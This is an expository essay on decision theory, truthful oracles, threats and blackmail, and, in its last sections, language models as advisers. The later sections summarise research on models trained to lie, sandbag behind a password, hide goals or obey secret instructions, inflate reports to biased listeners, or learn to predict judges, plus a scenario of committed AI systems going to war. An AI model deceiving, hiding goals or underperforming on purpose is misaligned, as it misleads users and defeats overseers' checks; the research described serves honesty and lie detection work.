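If the reader always pays, the letter proves that she has no termites, because if she had them, both things would be true and the predictor would not have written. If she always refuses, it proves that she does, because one of the two things must be true and she isn't going to pay. Two neighbours could therefore receive identical letters, believe them completely and correctly draw opposite conclusions.

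Now suppose she isn't sure what she will do. Let t be the chance of termites before the letter and q the chance that she is someone who pays, and suppose that one has no bearing on the other. Then

P(termites | letter) = t(1 − q) / [t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q]

With t at 1 per cent and q at one half, the chance of termites is still 1 per cent, so the letter gives her no evidence about them. That chance rises to one half if she is 99 per cent sure that she will refuse to pay, and falls to about one in ten thousand if she is 99 per cent sure that she will pay.

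The predictor writes whenever the letter would be true, so no hidden selection rule causes this, and the homeowner can safely update naively. But she has to know about herself, whereas the quiz contestant only had to know about the host.

If a homeowner knows that the predictor has looked into her case, she can learn just as much from not getting a letter. A payer who gets no letter has termites, and a refuser who gets no letter doesn't. Both kinds of owner therefore find out for certain whether they have termites, but payers without termites spend $1,000 and refusers without termites spend nothing.

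### Three ways to decide

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Once the homeowner has the letter, paying would indicate that she loses only $1,000 and refusing would indicate that she loses $1,000,000, so an evidential reasoner pays.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Paying can't remove termites or keep them away, so she will be $1,000 better off if she refuses, whether or not her house has termites.

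*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines functional decision theory as choosing the output of one's decision procedure that has the best effects across all instances of that procedure. The predictor decided whether to write by working out what the homeowner's procedure would produce. If it produces "pay", the letter comes when the house is sound, and if it produces "refuse", the letter comes when the house is infested. The chance of termites is 1 per cent either way. A functional reasoner therefore compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with one of $10,000 from refusing, and refuses.

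All three theories weight the value of each outcome by a probability, but they use different probabilities. In the table, do(x) means supposing that an outside intervention set x directly, without changing anything that led up to it.

| Theory | Probability used for an action a | The letter | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | P(outcome given a) | Pay | Take one box |
| Causal | P(outcome given do(a)) | Refuse | Take both |
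| Functional | P(outcome given do(my procedure outputs a)) | Refuse | Take one box |

Causal and functional decision theory recommend the same response to the letter but different choices in Newcomb's problem. Omega has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes. A functional reasoner takes only the closed box, because Omega's prediction depended on her decision procedure. If Omega had based its prediction only on the colour of her eyes, she would take both.

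To use the functional theory, she has to ask what would happen if her procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which is a little like asking what would follow if seven were even. Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of such questions, though they think the answers are clear enough in their examples. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report that its author later made public, argues that the functional theory is wrong.

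### The case for paying

One way to defend evidential decision theory is to deny that it recommends paying. Its supporters have defended it this way in a similar puzzle, where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. They reply that a woman who already feels the desire learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. In an earlier version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) say that this reply fails for the termite letter. The predictor responded to what the letter's recipient would do, so her choice remains evidence about the termites however well she knows her own desires.

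It is better to accept that the theory recommends paying and argue that she should pay. She already has the letter and is certain that it is true. Among owners who get the letter, all who pay have sound houses and all who refuse have termites. The causal argument includes a case in which she pays $1,000 and also loses $1,000,000, which the letter has ruled out. The averages in the table include owners who never got a letter, and she knows that she isn't one of them.

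This defence is weak because the predictor chose who would get a letter. Owners who would pay look fortunate because they get letters only when their houses are sound. In a town of 10,000 such owners, 100 would have termites, the same number as in a town of 10,000 refusers, and the other 9,900 would each pay $1,000.

An evidential reasoner can avoid this if she hears about the scheme early enough. Before any letter arrives, deciding to refuse is not evidence of termites, so by her own theory she should prefer a policy of refusing. She should even spend up to $990 on a lawyer who will block the payment, though once the letter comes she will beg the lawyer to allow the payment.

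The predictor could profit from her even if it read people correctly only 52 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory would still recommend paying, because refusing would raise the apparent chance of a $1,000,000 loss by enough to outweigh the $1,000 payment. Such a predictor might be honest, but its letters would often be false.

A predictor interested only in money could choose its recipients more carefully. It would check which houses were free of termites and write only to those owners who would pay, since it would gain nothing by writing to refusers. But if everyone knew this, receiving the letter would prove that the house was sound, and the reader would have much less reason to fear what a refusal might reveal. The predictor might therefore send some letters to refusers who do have termites, to keep the threat of bad news credible. Those refusers would get a free warning. If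 the warning let them avoid a tenth of the damage, and the predictor warned all of them, their average cost would fall from $10,000 to $9,000.

### An oracle that knows whether she will win

The letter connects a fact about the house with what its reader will do. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes an oracle that does the same with a baseball game. Mary will bet on a series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of them. She must place one of two bets on each game.

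| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 | −$1 |

On average, a bet on the Yankees gains 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox loses $0.70.

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the results tells her whether she will win. If it says she will win, she works out that she would win $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If it says she will lose, she would lose $2 on the Yankees and only $1 on the Red Sox. So if she is an evidential reasoner, she bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears. Over 1,000 games, of which the Yankees win 900, her results and those of someone who always bets on the Yankees are as follows.

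| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 900 games, +$1 each | 100 games, −$2 each | +$700 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 100 games, +$2 each | 900 games, −$1 each | −$700 |

The Red Sox bet does a dollar a game better in both middle columns but still loses $700 overall. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A Red Sox bettor gets $2 when the oracle says she will win, but it rarely tells her that.

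Arntzenius traces the mistake to dividing the possibilities into "I win" and "I lose". Which of these is likely depends on the bettor's choice, since nine in ten bets on the Yankees win but only one in ten bets on the Red Sox. The result of the game doesn't depend on her bet, so she can safely compare what she would gain or lose on each bet if the Yankees won and if the Red Sox won.

Arntzenius used the example to answer a common taunt against causal decision theory, that its followers leave Newcomb's problem poorer than evidential reasoners do. In this example, the evidential reasoner ends up poorer, and she can foresee it. She prefers to bet on the Yankees before the oracle speaks, but she knows she will prefer the Red Sox afterward, whichever answer it gives. Arntzenius holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a principle he names after Edith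 Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing.

### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

In Arntzenius's calculation, the causal reasoner ignores the oracle and keeps betting on the Yankees. But he assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will place. If she has one, the oracle's answer is evidence about the game. If she is told that she will win, she should think the Yankees are exactly as likely to win as she is to bet on them. Betting on the Yankees is then better only if she is more than two thirds sure that she will bet on them. If she is told that she will lose, it is better only if she is less than one third sure.

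*Decision and Foreknowledge*, by Gallow, defends causal decision theory in cases of this kind. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause, as they might if the oracle were a time traveller. He argues that such knowledge creates no new problems for the theory, and his argument also applies to Mary's bets.

In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left a present for you and one for your sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either present, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. Gallow says that you have no reason to prefer either present, because the sticker can't move the toy. If you are tempted to put it on your own, he thinks you are mistaking control over what you will have reason to believe about the presents for control over what is inside them.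 A modified causal theory by Hitchcock, however, requires you to put the sticker on your own present. On that theory, you work out what each action would lead to before taking the oracle's news into account, and the same reasoning would have Mary bet on the Red Sox.

He suggests imagining a better-informed friend. A friend who could see inside the presents would think it pointless to pay $90 to put the sticker on one of them. Mary's friend might already know the score. If the Yankees have won, she knows that Mary would gain $1 by betting on them and lose $1 by betting on the Red Sox. If the Red Sox have won, she knows that Mary would lose $2 by betting on the Yankees and gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox. Winning bets on the Red Sox pay more, but she would not recommend them for that reason in either case.

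The friend's view also explains why the causal advice to Mary keeps changing. When the oracle says that she will lose, whichever bet she is about to place is the wrong one. Gallow compares cases like this to an older puzzle, Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Causal decision theory recommends whichever city you don't expect to be in. Gallow thinks this instability is a real fault in the theory, but an old one that can arise from ordinary predictions. He also thinks the theory is right that if you are walking towards Death, the other city would have saved you.

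Levinstein and Soares find that hard to accept. In a variant from Ahmed, you can pay a dollar for a truly random coin whose fall Death can't predict. If you pick the city by flipping it, you have an even chance of surviving instead of facing certain death. Yet Levinstein and Soares calculate that you shouldn't buy the coin according to the usual versions of causal decision theory, on which the purchase costs a dollar and can't change where Death is waiting. This is a stronger objection than the instability, because you can foresee that you will do better if you buy the coin.

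Gallow's other main point is that something can be known without being inevitable. Suppose an oracle tells a pauper that he will survive tomorrow's battle. His chance of surviving is 90 per cent in armour and 10 per cent without it, and armour would cost his life's savings. He can't infer from the promise alone that he would survive without armour and so needn't buy it. If he does buy it, the armour will probably be what saves him, and that may be why the oracle could promise that he would live.

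In a starker case, the oracle tells you that you will take $1 when you could have $100. Gallow says you should take the $100 and conclude that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what it said. This works for his oracle, which is only generally accurate, but someone certain that her oracle never errs can't reason this way. Gallow's advice may still be right for her, but, as with Omega's five-dollar prediction, an oracle that never errs won't make the prediction to anyone who would defy it.

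### Predictions about bets not placed

In *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, Leong thinks the error is to extend the oracle's answer to the bet that Mary doesn't place. If the oracle knows that the Yankees will win, and that Mary will bet on them if it tells her she will win her bet, it can safely tell her that she will win. Its answer doesn't cover what would have happened if she had been going to bet on the Red Sox. In that case, it would have told her something else.

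A reader of the post objected that Mary doesn't yet know which bet she will place. The oracle's answer will be correct for whichever bet she places, so she might reasonably assume that it is correct as she considers each one. Once a truthful oracle has told Mary that she will win, she can be certain that if she bets on the Red Sox, she will win. This is easy to confuse with the claim that she would win if she were to bet on them instead of the Yankees. That claim doesn't follow, because switching her bet wouldn't change the result of the game. Likewise, the homeowner can be certain that if she pays, she has no termites, even though paying wouldn't get rid of them.

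The second conclusion would be justified if the speaker could control the result. Another reader imagined someone who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins her bet, or so that she loses it. In either case she should bet on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1, or lose $1 instead of $2. An oracle that can fix the game could use the same words as one that only foresees it.

None of this matters when the truth of the oracle's statement doesn't depend on her choice. If it says that a taxi will arrive in a minute, she can fetch her coat. If it says that the Yankees will lose, she should bet on the Red Sox, because the Yankees will lose whichever bet she places.

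Mary may be able to get something useful even from an oracle that will discuss only her own bets. Leong points out that some policies leave the oracle with nothing true to say, such as doing the opposite of whatever Omega predicts. Suppose Mary bets on the Red Sox if told that she will win and on the Yankees if told that she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either prediction would be false. If the oracle is allowed to stay silent, she can also bet on the Yankees whenever it says nothing, and she then wins a dollar in every game the Yankees win.

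When the Red Sox are going to win, the oracle can say "you will win", and she gains $2, or it can say "you will lose" or nothing, and she loses $2. Depending on what the oracle wants, she makes between 70 cents and $1.10 a game on average. A hostile oracle can therefore hold her to the 70 cents she would have made by ignoring it, but it can't make her do worse.

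## An oracle that can make its own statements true

An oracle that can act may cause what it announces even if nobody reacts to the announcement. The founder's forecast, by contrast, came true only because her investors reacted to it, and whoever wrote the termite letter hadn't put the termites in the house. Suppose a truthful oracle that is strong enough to knock down a bridge tells a village engineer, "This bridge will fall this week." She can be certain that the bridge will fall, but she can't be certain whether it is weak or the oracle is going to attack it.

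Say that 1 per cent of bridges are unsound and would fall this week unaided. The oracle announces every fall, and it would bring down a sound bridge with probability s. It is then certain to announce the fall of an unsound bridge and announces the fall of a sound one with probability s. Bayes' rule gives

P(unsound | announcement) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × s)

| Chance that the oracle would bring down a sound bridge | Chance that the announced bridge was unsound | Share of all bridges that fall |
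|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | about 50% | about 2% |
| 10% | about 9% | about 11% |

An oracle that destroys only one sound bridge in a hundred causes about half the falls it announces, because sound bridges outnumber unsound ones by 99 to 1. The engineer can't learn this from the oracle's record, since every announcement comes true in all three rows. She would learn more by comparing the number of falls with the number before the oracle arrived, or by examining the rubble.

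If a truthful oracle tells an engineer that a bridge will fall, she can't use the announcement to save it, because such an oracle, like Omega, can make a prediction only to someone who won't prove it false. If she always repairs a bridge after hearing this, and her repairs always fix an unsound one, she will hear it only about bridges that the oracle itself is going to bring down. The oracle then can't announce every fall, because an unsound bridge would fall on its own only if the oracle kept quiet.

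A useful warning has to be conditional, such as "This bridge will fall this week if you do nothing." Suppose the oracle says this about exactly the bridges that would fall if she did nothing, so the percentages in the table still apply. A repair costs $10,000 and prevents $50,000 of damage if the bridge is unsound, but it won't stop an oracle that means to destroy a sound bridge. She should pay for the repair only if the bridge is more than 20 per cent likely to be unsound, which is true only if the oracle would bring down fewer than about 4 per cent of sound bridges. If it would bring down 10 per cent, she might do better to spend the money on a guard. If she has no idea what it would do, the chance that the bridge is unsound could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent.

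### Forecasting a fall and planning one

She could ask the oracle why the bridge will fall. The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished estimates of the future from expressions of intention by how a speaker would justify them. The two may have the same grammar. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* uses the example "I am going to fail this exam", which a student might say because he hasn't learned the material or because he has decided to fail. In the first case he would cite evidence, and in the second he would explain what he hoped to gain by failing.

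The answer "Because a pier is cracked" is evidence about the bridge, while "Because the village owes me money" is the oracle's reason for acting. But the oracle could be planning an attack even if the pier is cracked. The engineer should instead ask, "Would the bridge fall this week if you left it alone?" A truthful yes or no would settle the matter, though the oracle may decline to answer.

A forecast can also be a reason for a decision. Hieronymi (2026) points out in *Prediction and Decision* that you might lose a match on purpose because you expect to lose it anyway and want to save your strength. Likewise, an oracle that expects a bridge to collapse soon might knock it down while nobody is on it.

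Hieronymi's argument suggests that it would also be a poor excuse for the oracle to say that it merely foresees its own attack, as it would foresee a flood. She distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. A patient may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a terminal illness whatever she decides, so she is uncertain of the outcome but cannot affect it. Someone who is sure that she will marry her partner still has to decide to do it. The oracle's attack is like the marriage, because even if the oracle is certain of it, it depends on the oracle's decision.

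Anscombe imagines a man buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if either man's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. An oracle that can't act is like the detective. If it said that a bridge would fall by Sunday and the bridge is still standing on Saturday night, it can only prepare to admit a mistake. An oracle that can act could push the bridge over, and if it cares enough about never having said anything false, it now has a reason to do so, even if it had no such plan when it spoke.

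### Meaning it and doing it

Anscombe notes that a statement such as "I will leave the bridge alone" can be false because the speaker is lying or because he doesn't carry out his intention. An honest speaker can mean what he says on Monday and change his mind on Thursday, but a truthful one has to do what he said. For an oracle that makes no mistakes, honesty and truthfulness require the same thing, because on Monday it already knows what it will do on Thursday. If an honest speaker can misjudge what he will do, the engineer also has to consider what might change his mind, without knowing his aims.

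To say honestly what he will do, a speaker may need to believe he will do it as well as intend to. Suppose your roommate tells you you're out of eggs, and you reply, "I will go to the store today." According to Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, you seem to express both an intention to go and a belief that you will. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, argues that a promise is a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it or believes that he won't. His example is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and intends to do his best, but thinks the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. Marsili also gave native English speakers stories in which a character made a promise but lacked only the intention to keep it or only the belief that he would, and they judged both kinds of promise to be lies.

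A literal-minded oracle could use the words "I promise" to mislead without saying anything false. The philosopher J. L. Austin once held that a promise made without intending to keep it is wrong but isn't a lie. On that view, an oracle could truthfully say "I promise to leave the bridge alone" and knock it down an hour later, because it did make the promise. Austin later changed his position, and Marsili replies that nobody can promise to do something without also asserting that they will do it. The engineer can avoid the dispute by asking the oracle to say, "I will leave the bridge alone."

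### Threats and promises

The oracle may instead say, "I will bring the bridge down unless you pay me." Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on someone who acts against one's wishes. Suppose destroying the bridge would take effort and gain the speaker nothing. If a known liar made this threat, the engineer could refuse to pay, because the liar would have no reason to carry it out afterwards.

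In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) studied how people make such threats believable. His general advice is to make them true. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. He could make a binding bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he can sincerely refuse it, and he only has to show the seller the bet to be believed.

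Schelling also imagines a society in which only some people are absolutely bound by anything they say with the words "cross my heart". If everyone knows who they are, they can make final offers, while everyone else can only bargain. An oracle with a reputation for truthfulness has this advantage whenever it says what it will do. If it tells the engineer that it will destroy the bridge unless she pays, she can be certain that she cannot both refuse to pay and keep the bridge.

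Truthfulness lets an oracle make more threats only if speaking changes what it does later. An oracle that keeps its word because it gave its word can threaten anything it is able to do, but if it only describes what it would have done anyway, it can't threaten an act it would have no reason to perform. It can still tell others about its incentives, as a company does when it says it will cut its price if a competitor cuts its own.

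Honesty also makes promises possible. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but the prisoner can't find a way to convince him that he won't inform on his captor. If the kidnapper knew that the prisoner always kept his word, a promise not to inform would be enough. A threat usually needs a promise too, because the engineer has no reason to pay if the oracle will destroy the bridge either way.

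A truthful speaker, however, can't back out of a threat that fails, even though both sides might by then prefer to forget it. The oracle could leave itself a loophole by adding "unless you treat me fairly", and decide afterwards that she had treated it fairly. But Schelling warns that a loophole the other side can see weakens the threat.

### The Countess and the Baron

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong presents a model by Yudkowsky in which Baron Chastity threatens to reveal his affair with the Countess of Rectitude. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of well-being. If she pays him, she loses 10 units and he gains 10. He can choose among four tactics.

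| The Baron's tactic | Her best reply | Baron's result | Countess's result | Baron's result if she always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | +10 | −10 | −100 |

If the Baron can bind himself to a tactic and the Countess takes his choice as fixed, he does best with the last tactic, blackmail. He never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace. He needs the Countess to believe that he has bound himself, and if he had a reputation for always keeping his word, he could simply tell her.

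If the Baron knows that the Countess always refuses, he would lose 100 by blackmailing her and does better to keep quiet. If he isn't sure, he gains 10 when she pays and loses 100 when she doesn't, so a threat is worth making only if she is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, likely to pay. A bluffer who would keep quiet after a refusal loses nothing by trying, but a Countess who knows he is bluffing won't pay. Honesty therefore makes the Baron's threat effective, but also risky to use on someone who might refuse.

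The Countess's policy protects her less when the Baron loses little by carrying out his threat. If he lost only 1 unit by revealing the affair, he would gain on average by threatening her even if she refused nine times in ten.

Refusing also protects her against threats that the Baron would never have carried out. In elementary logic, "if you refuse, I will reveal the affair" is false only if she refuses and he doesn't reveal it. If he foresees that she will pay, he can make this threat without saying anything false, even if he would have kept the secret had she refused. If he foresees that she will refuse, he can truthfully make only the threats he will carry out.

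But suppose a newspaper would pay him enough to leave him 5 units better off after revealing the affair. He would then reveal it if she refused to pay, whether or not he had threatened to. Refusing would leave her 100 units worse off, when she could have paid him 10 to keep quiet. She should therefore refuse if he would reveal the affair only to carry out a threat, but consider paying if he would otherwise reveal it for his own reasons. She has to know what he wants to tell these cases apart, and a listener who doesn't know an oracle's aims may be unable to make the same distinction.

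### Who commits first

A reader of Armstrong's post asked what would stop the Countess from committing in advance never to give in to blackmail. Another reader replied that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has committed himself and she knows it, she can only choose between losing 10 and losing 100. Schelling similarly says that the time to be obstinate is before the other side commits to the threat.

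One answer is that she doesn't need to announce anything. If the Baron can work out how she makes decisions, he will see that she would refuse and won't bind himself to a threat that would lose him 100. This works only if he works out her policy before he commits. He might instead resolve to threaten her whatever her policy is, and if she always refuses, they both lose 100. This problem doesn't arise in the model because, by assumption, she treats his choice as fixed while he takes her reaction into account. Armstrong notes that they can't both have this advantage, but the model includes no account of how either of them would get it.

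In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo generalizes the objection. Agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit themselves early, before they have learned much, because others will then have to adapt to them. If two agents do this without knowing about each other, the result can be disastrous. In his example, two AI systems each alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of a reasonable demand. They meet years later and go to war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that it deserves much more thought.

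*On Functional Decision Theory* argues against refusing to pay a blackmailer once the threat has been made. If paying one dollar, once, would save you from ruin, you should pay, because you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. It concedes that people with a reputation for refusing receive fewer threats, but suggests that pride could have the same effect. If giving in hurt a Countess's pride by more than 90 units, she would rather have the Baron reveal the affair than pay him, so she would refuse without a new theory of rational choice.

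If the Baron were a truthful oracle, making the threat would commit him to carrying it out, so the Countess's policy could protect her only if he took her policy into account before he spoke. Schelling mentions another defence, being unavailable for messages, since a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. The village engineer could refuse to listen to the oracle for the same reason, but then nobody would warn her about the unsound bridges.

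## Language models as truthful advisers

A language model is a computer program that learns from a huge collection of text how to write replies. Someone who asks one for advice is in much the same position as the village engineer. The model often has more information than she does, and she may not know what goals its developer trained it to pursue or what instructions the company offering it has added. Some models also act through tools, so they can cause some of the things they report. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests how openly they describe what they did.

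She also cannot be sure that everything the model says is true, so she has to judge how likely it would be to make a given statement if that statement were false.

To reduce that chance, Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely false. Institutions would check systems against this standard before and after release. An outsider can judge a falsehood more easily than a lie, because a lie depends on what the speaker believed.

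A system could meet this standard and still mislead people with true statements, as the recruiter misled Claire. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that simple fact-checking misses such statements, and suggests that a system with its own aim may prefer them for that reason. A listener could still rely on the content of what a system that met the standard told her.

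### An adviser with a known bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a reason to mislead, using a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses a number. She wants to match the number the model saw, but the model scores best if she chooses a number higher than that by a fixed amount, called its bias. The model can send a false message without a direct penalty, and the listener can't check it.

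Suppose the bias is 0.12. If the listener believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them, so in theory she can't rely on them. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is below or above 0.26. She then chooses the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants her to choose 0.38, halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which message he sends. He prefers "low" for smaller numbers and "high" for larger ones, so he has no reason to lie about the range. If the bias were small enough, he could credibly report more than two ranges.

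The researchers planned for four models and 12,000 messages, then extended the study to eight models and 39,569 messages. They scored how much the messages revealed from 0, meaning nothing, to 1, meaning that a listener could work out which twentieth of the range the number was in. The observed figures leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, because 16 per cent of its messages broke the required format.

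| Bias | Most ranges the theory allows | Information predicted | Information observed | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. But the models did so in an unusual way, by adding the bias to the true number and sending the total. A model that saw 0.40 and had a bias of 0.12 would typically send 0.52. A listener who has learned this habit can subtract 0.12 to recover the true number, just as the listener in the share example could correct for a promoter who always overstated by a dollar.

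This isn't honesty, because 0.52 is false as a report of what the model saw. It could be a recommendation, but then it is neither true nor false. The models behaved almost the same way when the researchers told them accuracy and honesty were important.

The experiment also does not show that the model is candid, because the model had only one relevant fact and was required to send a message, so it had no chance to volunteer anything. The high scores also depend on the listener having seen many messages alongside the true numbers. A listener who knew only that the bias was between 0 and 0.12 could infer from "0.52" only that the number was between 0.40 and 0.52. A listener who took the figure at face value would act exactly as the model's goal required.

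Vagueness wouldn't have helped the models anyway. A sender's penalty is the squared distance between the listener's choice and the sender's target. If the listener has learned to subtract the bias, she chooses the true number, and a sender with a bias of 0.12 has a penalty of 0.0144. If the same sender says only "low" or "high", its average penalty is about 0.050. When told how many ranges the theory allows, the four models that reason step by step before answering stated a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, while the other four almost never did. The hint increased the senders' penalties in 29 of 32 comparisons.

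Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore reject both the conclusion that language models can't strategise and the conclusion that they are honest. They want the next experiment to use a setting in which being vague benefits the model. That would better test how a model behaves towards a listener it could gain from misleading.

### Training models to be honest

The AI company Anthropic has tested ways to make models lie less and to detect the lies that remain. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They ran tests in five settings on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced.

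| Setting | How the model lies |
|---|---|
| Harm pressure | It gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful |
| Role-play pressure | It makes false statements in a role that encourages lying, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter |
| Password lock | It does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | It obeys an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it |
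| Hidden goal | It tries to please the software that scores its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and denies having this goal |

In the last three settings, researchers had trained the models to behave this way.

To show that the models were lying rather than mistaken, the researchers checked, among other things, that the models answered correctly when they were under no pressure to lie. Lying was harder to establish for the password-locked model, which may not have noticed its own errors. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, it pointed out the mistake after 77 per cent of its wrong solutions, but it also found fault with 40 per cent of its correct ones.

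The most effective method was further training on examples of honesty from unrelated situations. In one example, the model plays a car adviser instructed to play down safety problems, and it learns to confess this when a driver asks. The researchers ruled out training on the lies they were testing for, because honesty matters most when nobody can check the answers. The training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt asking for honesty raised it to 65 per cent.

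About a third of the answers were therefore still dishonest. The best method reached about 80 per cent or more under harm pressure, under role-play pressure and with the secret instruction, but it recovered only 58 per cent of the password-locked model's full performance. The models did worst on questions about hidden goals, which are the questions a listener who doesn't know an adviser's aims most needs to ask. With honesty training alone, they answered 36 per cent of those questions honestly. These rates don't show how often the models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which the models often lied.

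The researchers also tried to give the model a separate mode, opened by a marker, in which it would make only honest statements. Forethought has proposed the reverse, where a company promises to be honest with its models between two markers. The model still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training that mode also made its ordinary answers more honest.

To detect lies, the researchers asked each model to judge whether transcripts of its own answers contained falsehoods. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.82 on average, and 0.88 after honesty training with an honesty prompt.

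A detector can be useful even if an answer it flags is probably honest. Most of the detectors flagged about 5 per cent of a model's answers to ordinary questions. Suppose one flags 80 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in a hundred is a lie. A flagged answer then has about a 14 per cent chance of being a lie, compared with 0.2 per cent for an unflagged one. This difference would help a company choose transcripts for review.

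Some of the models were also easier to catch because researchers had trained them to lie, but not to defend the same lie when asked about it in another context. Wang and colleagues made little effort to create models that would lie consistently, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on such a model.

### Rewarding answers the judge believes

Training a model to give honest answers is hardest when it knows things that its trainers can't check. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting the model to report those things. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad approach to this problem can't guarantee success.

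In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer examines the code and rewards each answer she agrees with. If she judges all 1,000 training programs correctly, a system that reports what it believes about the code can earn all 1,000 rewards. So can an "evaluation simulator", the paper's term for a system that predicts what the engineer will conclude. The two give different answers only when a program has a fault too subtle for her to find. The honest system reports the fault, while the simulator calls the program correct, as she would.

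We can't distinguish these systems by their training record, for the same reason that we couldn't distinguish an honest oracle from a patient deceiver by ten small truths. But the simulator needn't want to deceive anyone. It has learned to predict what the engineer will think of the code rather than judge whether the code is correct.

The problem gets worse if the engineer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly approves ten faulty programs, in a pattern the system can learn. The honest system now earns 990 rewards, while the simulator still earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is good enough at earning rewards is a simulator. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would reward the simulator again.

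If the judge makes no mistakes during training, the theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. This result assumes that she would make a mistake in some situation that training doesn't cover, and that the training method doesn't favour any one system over others that earn equal rewards. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator or rule out an honest system.

The paper also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. It therefore doesn't address the further difficulty of questioning a system that understands the world in a completely different way. The result applies even to systems that only answer questions and have no goals of their own.

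A developer could avoid the theorem's limits by using something other than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might show whether the system is representing the code or the engineer. A training method might also happen to favour honest systems, perhaps because reporting a belief is simpler to learn than predicting a judge. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the developer would need evidence for it.

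Anthropic's results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out certainty for a large class of methods but allows improvement. Honesty training on unrelated examples partly carried over to lies the trainers hadn't covered.

### Misleading with true statements

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a recruiter who misleads people without lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes of a model's internal activity to detect lies, and it explicitly excludes misleading but true statements. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 tests of deception and found that all of them covered made-up claims, 18 per cent covered omission, and only three dealt at all with true statements that mislead. Such statements are hard to test for because the researcher has to decide what a listener would conclude from them.

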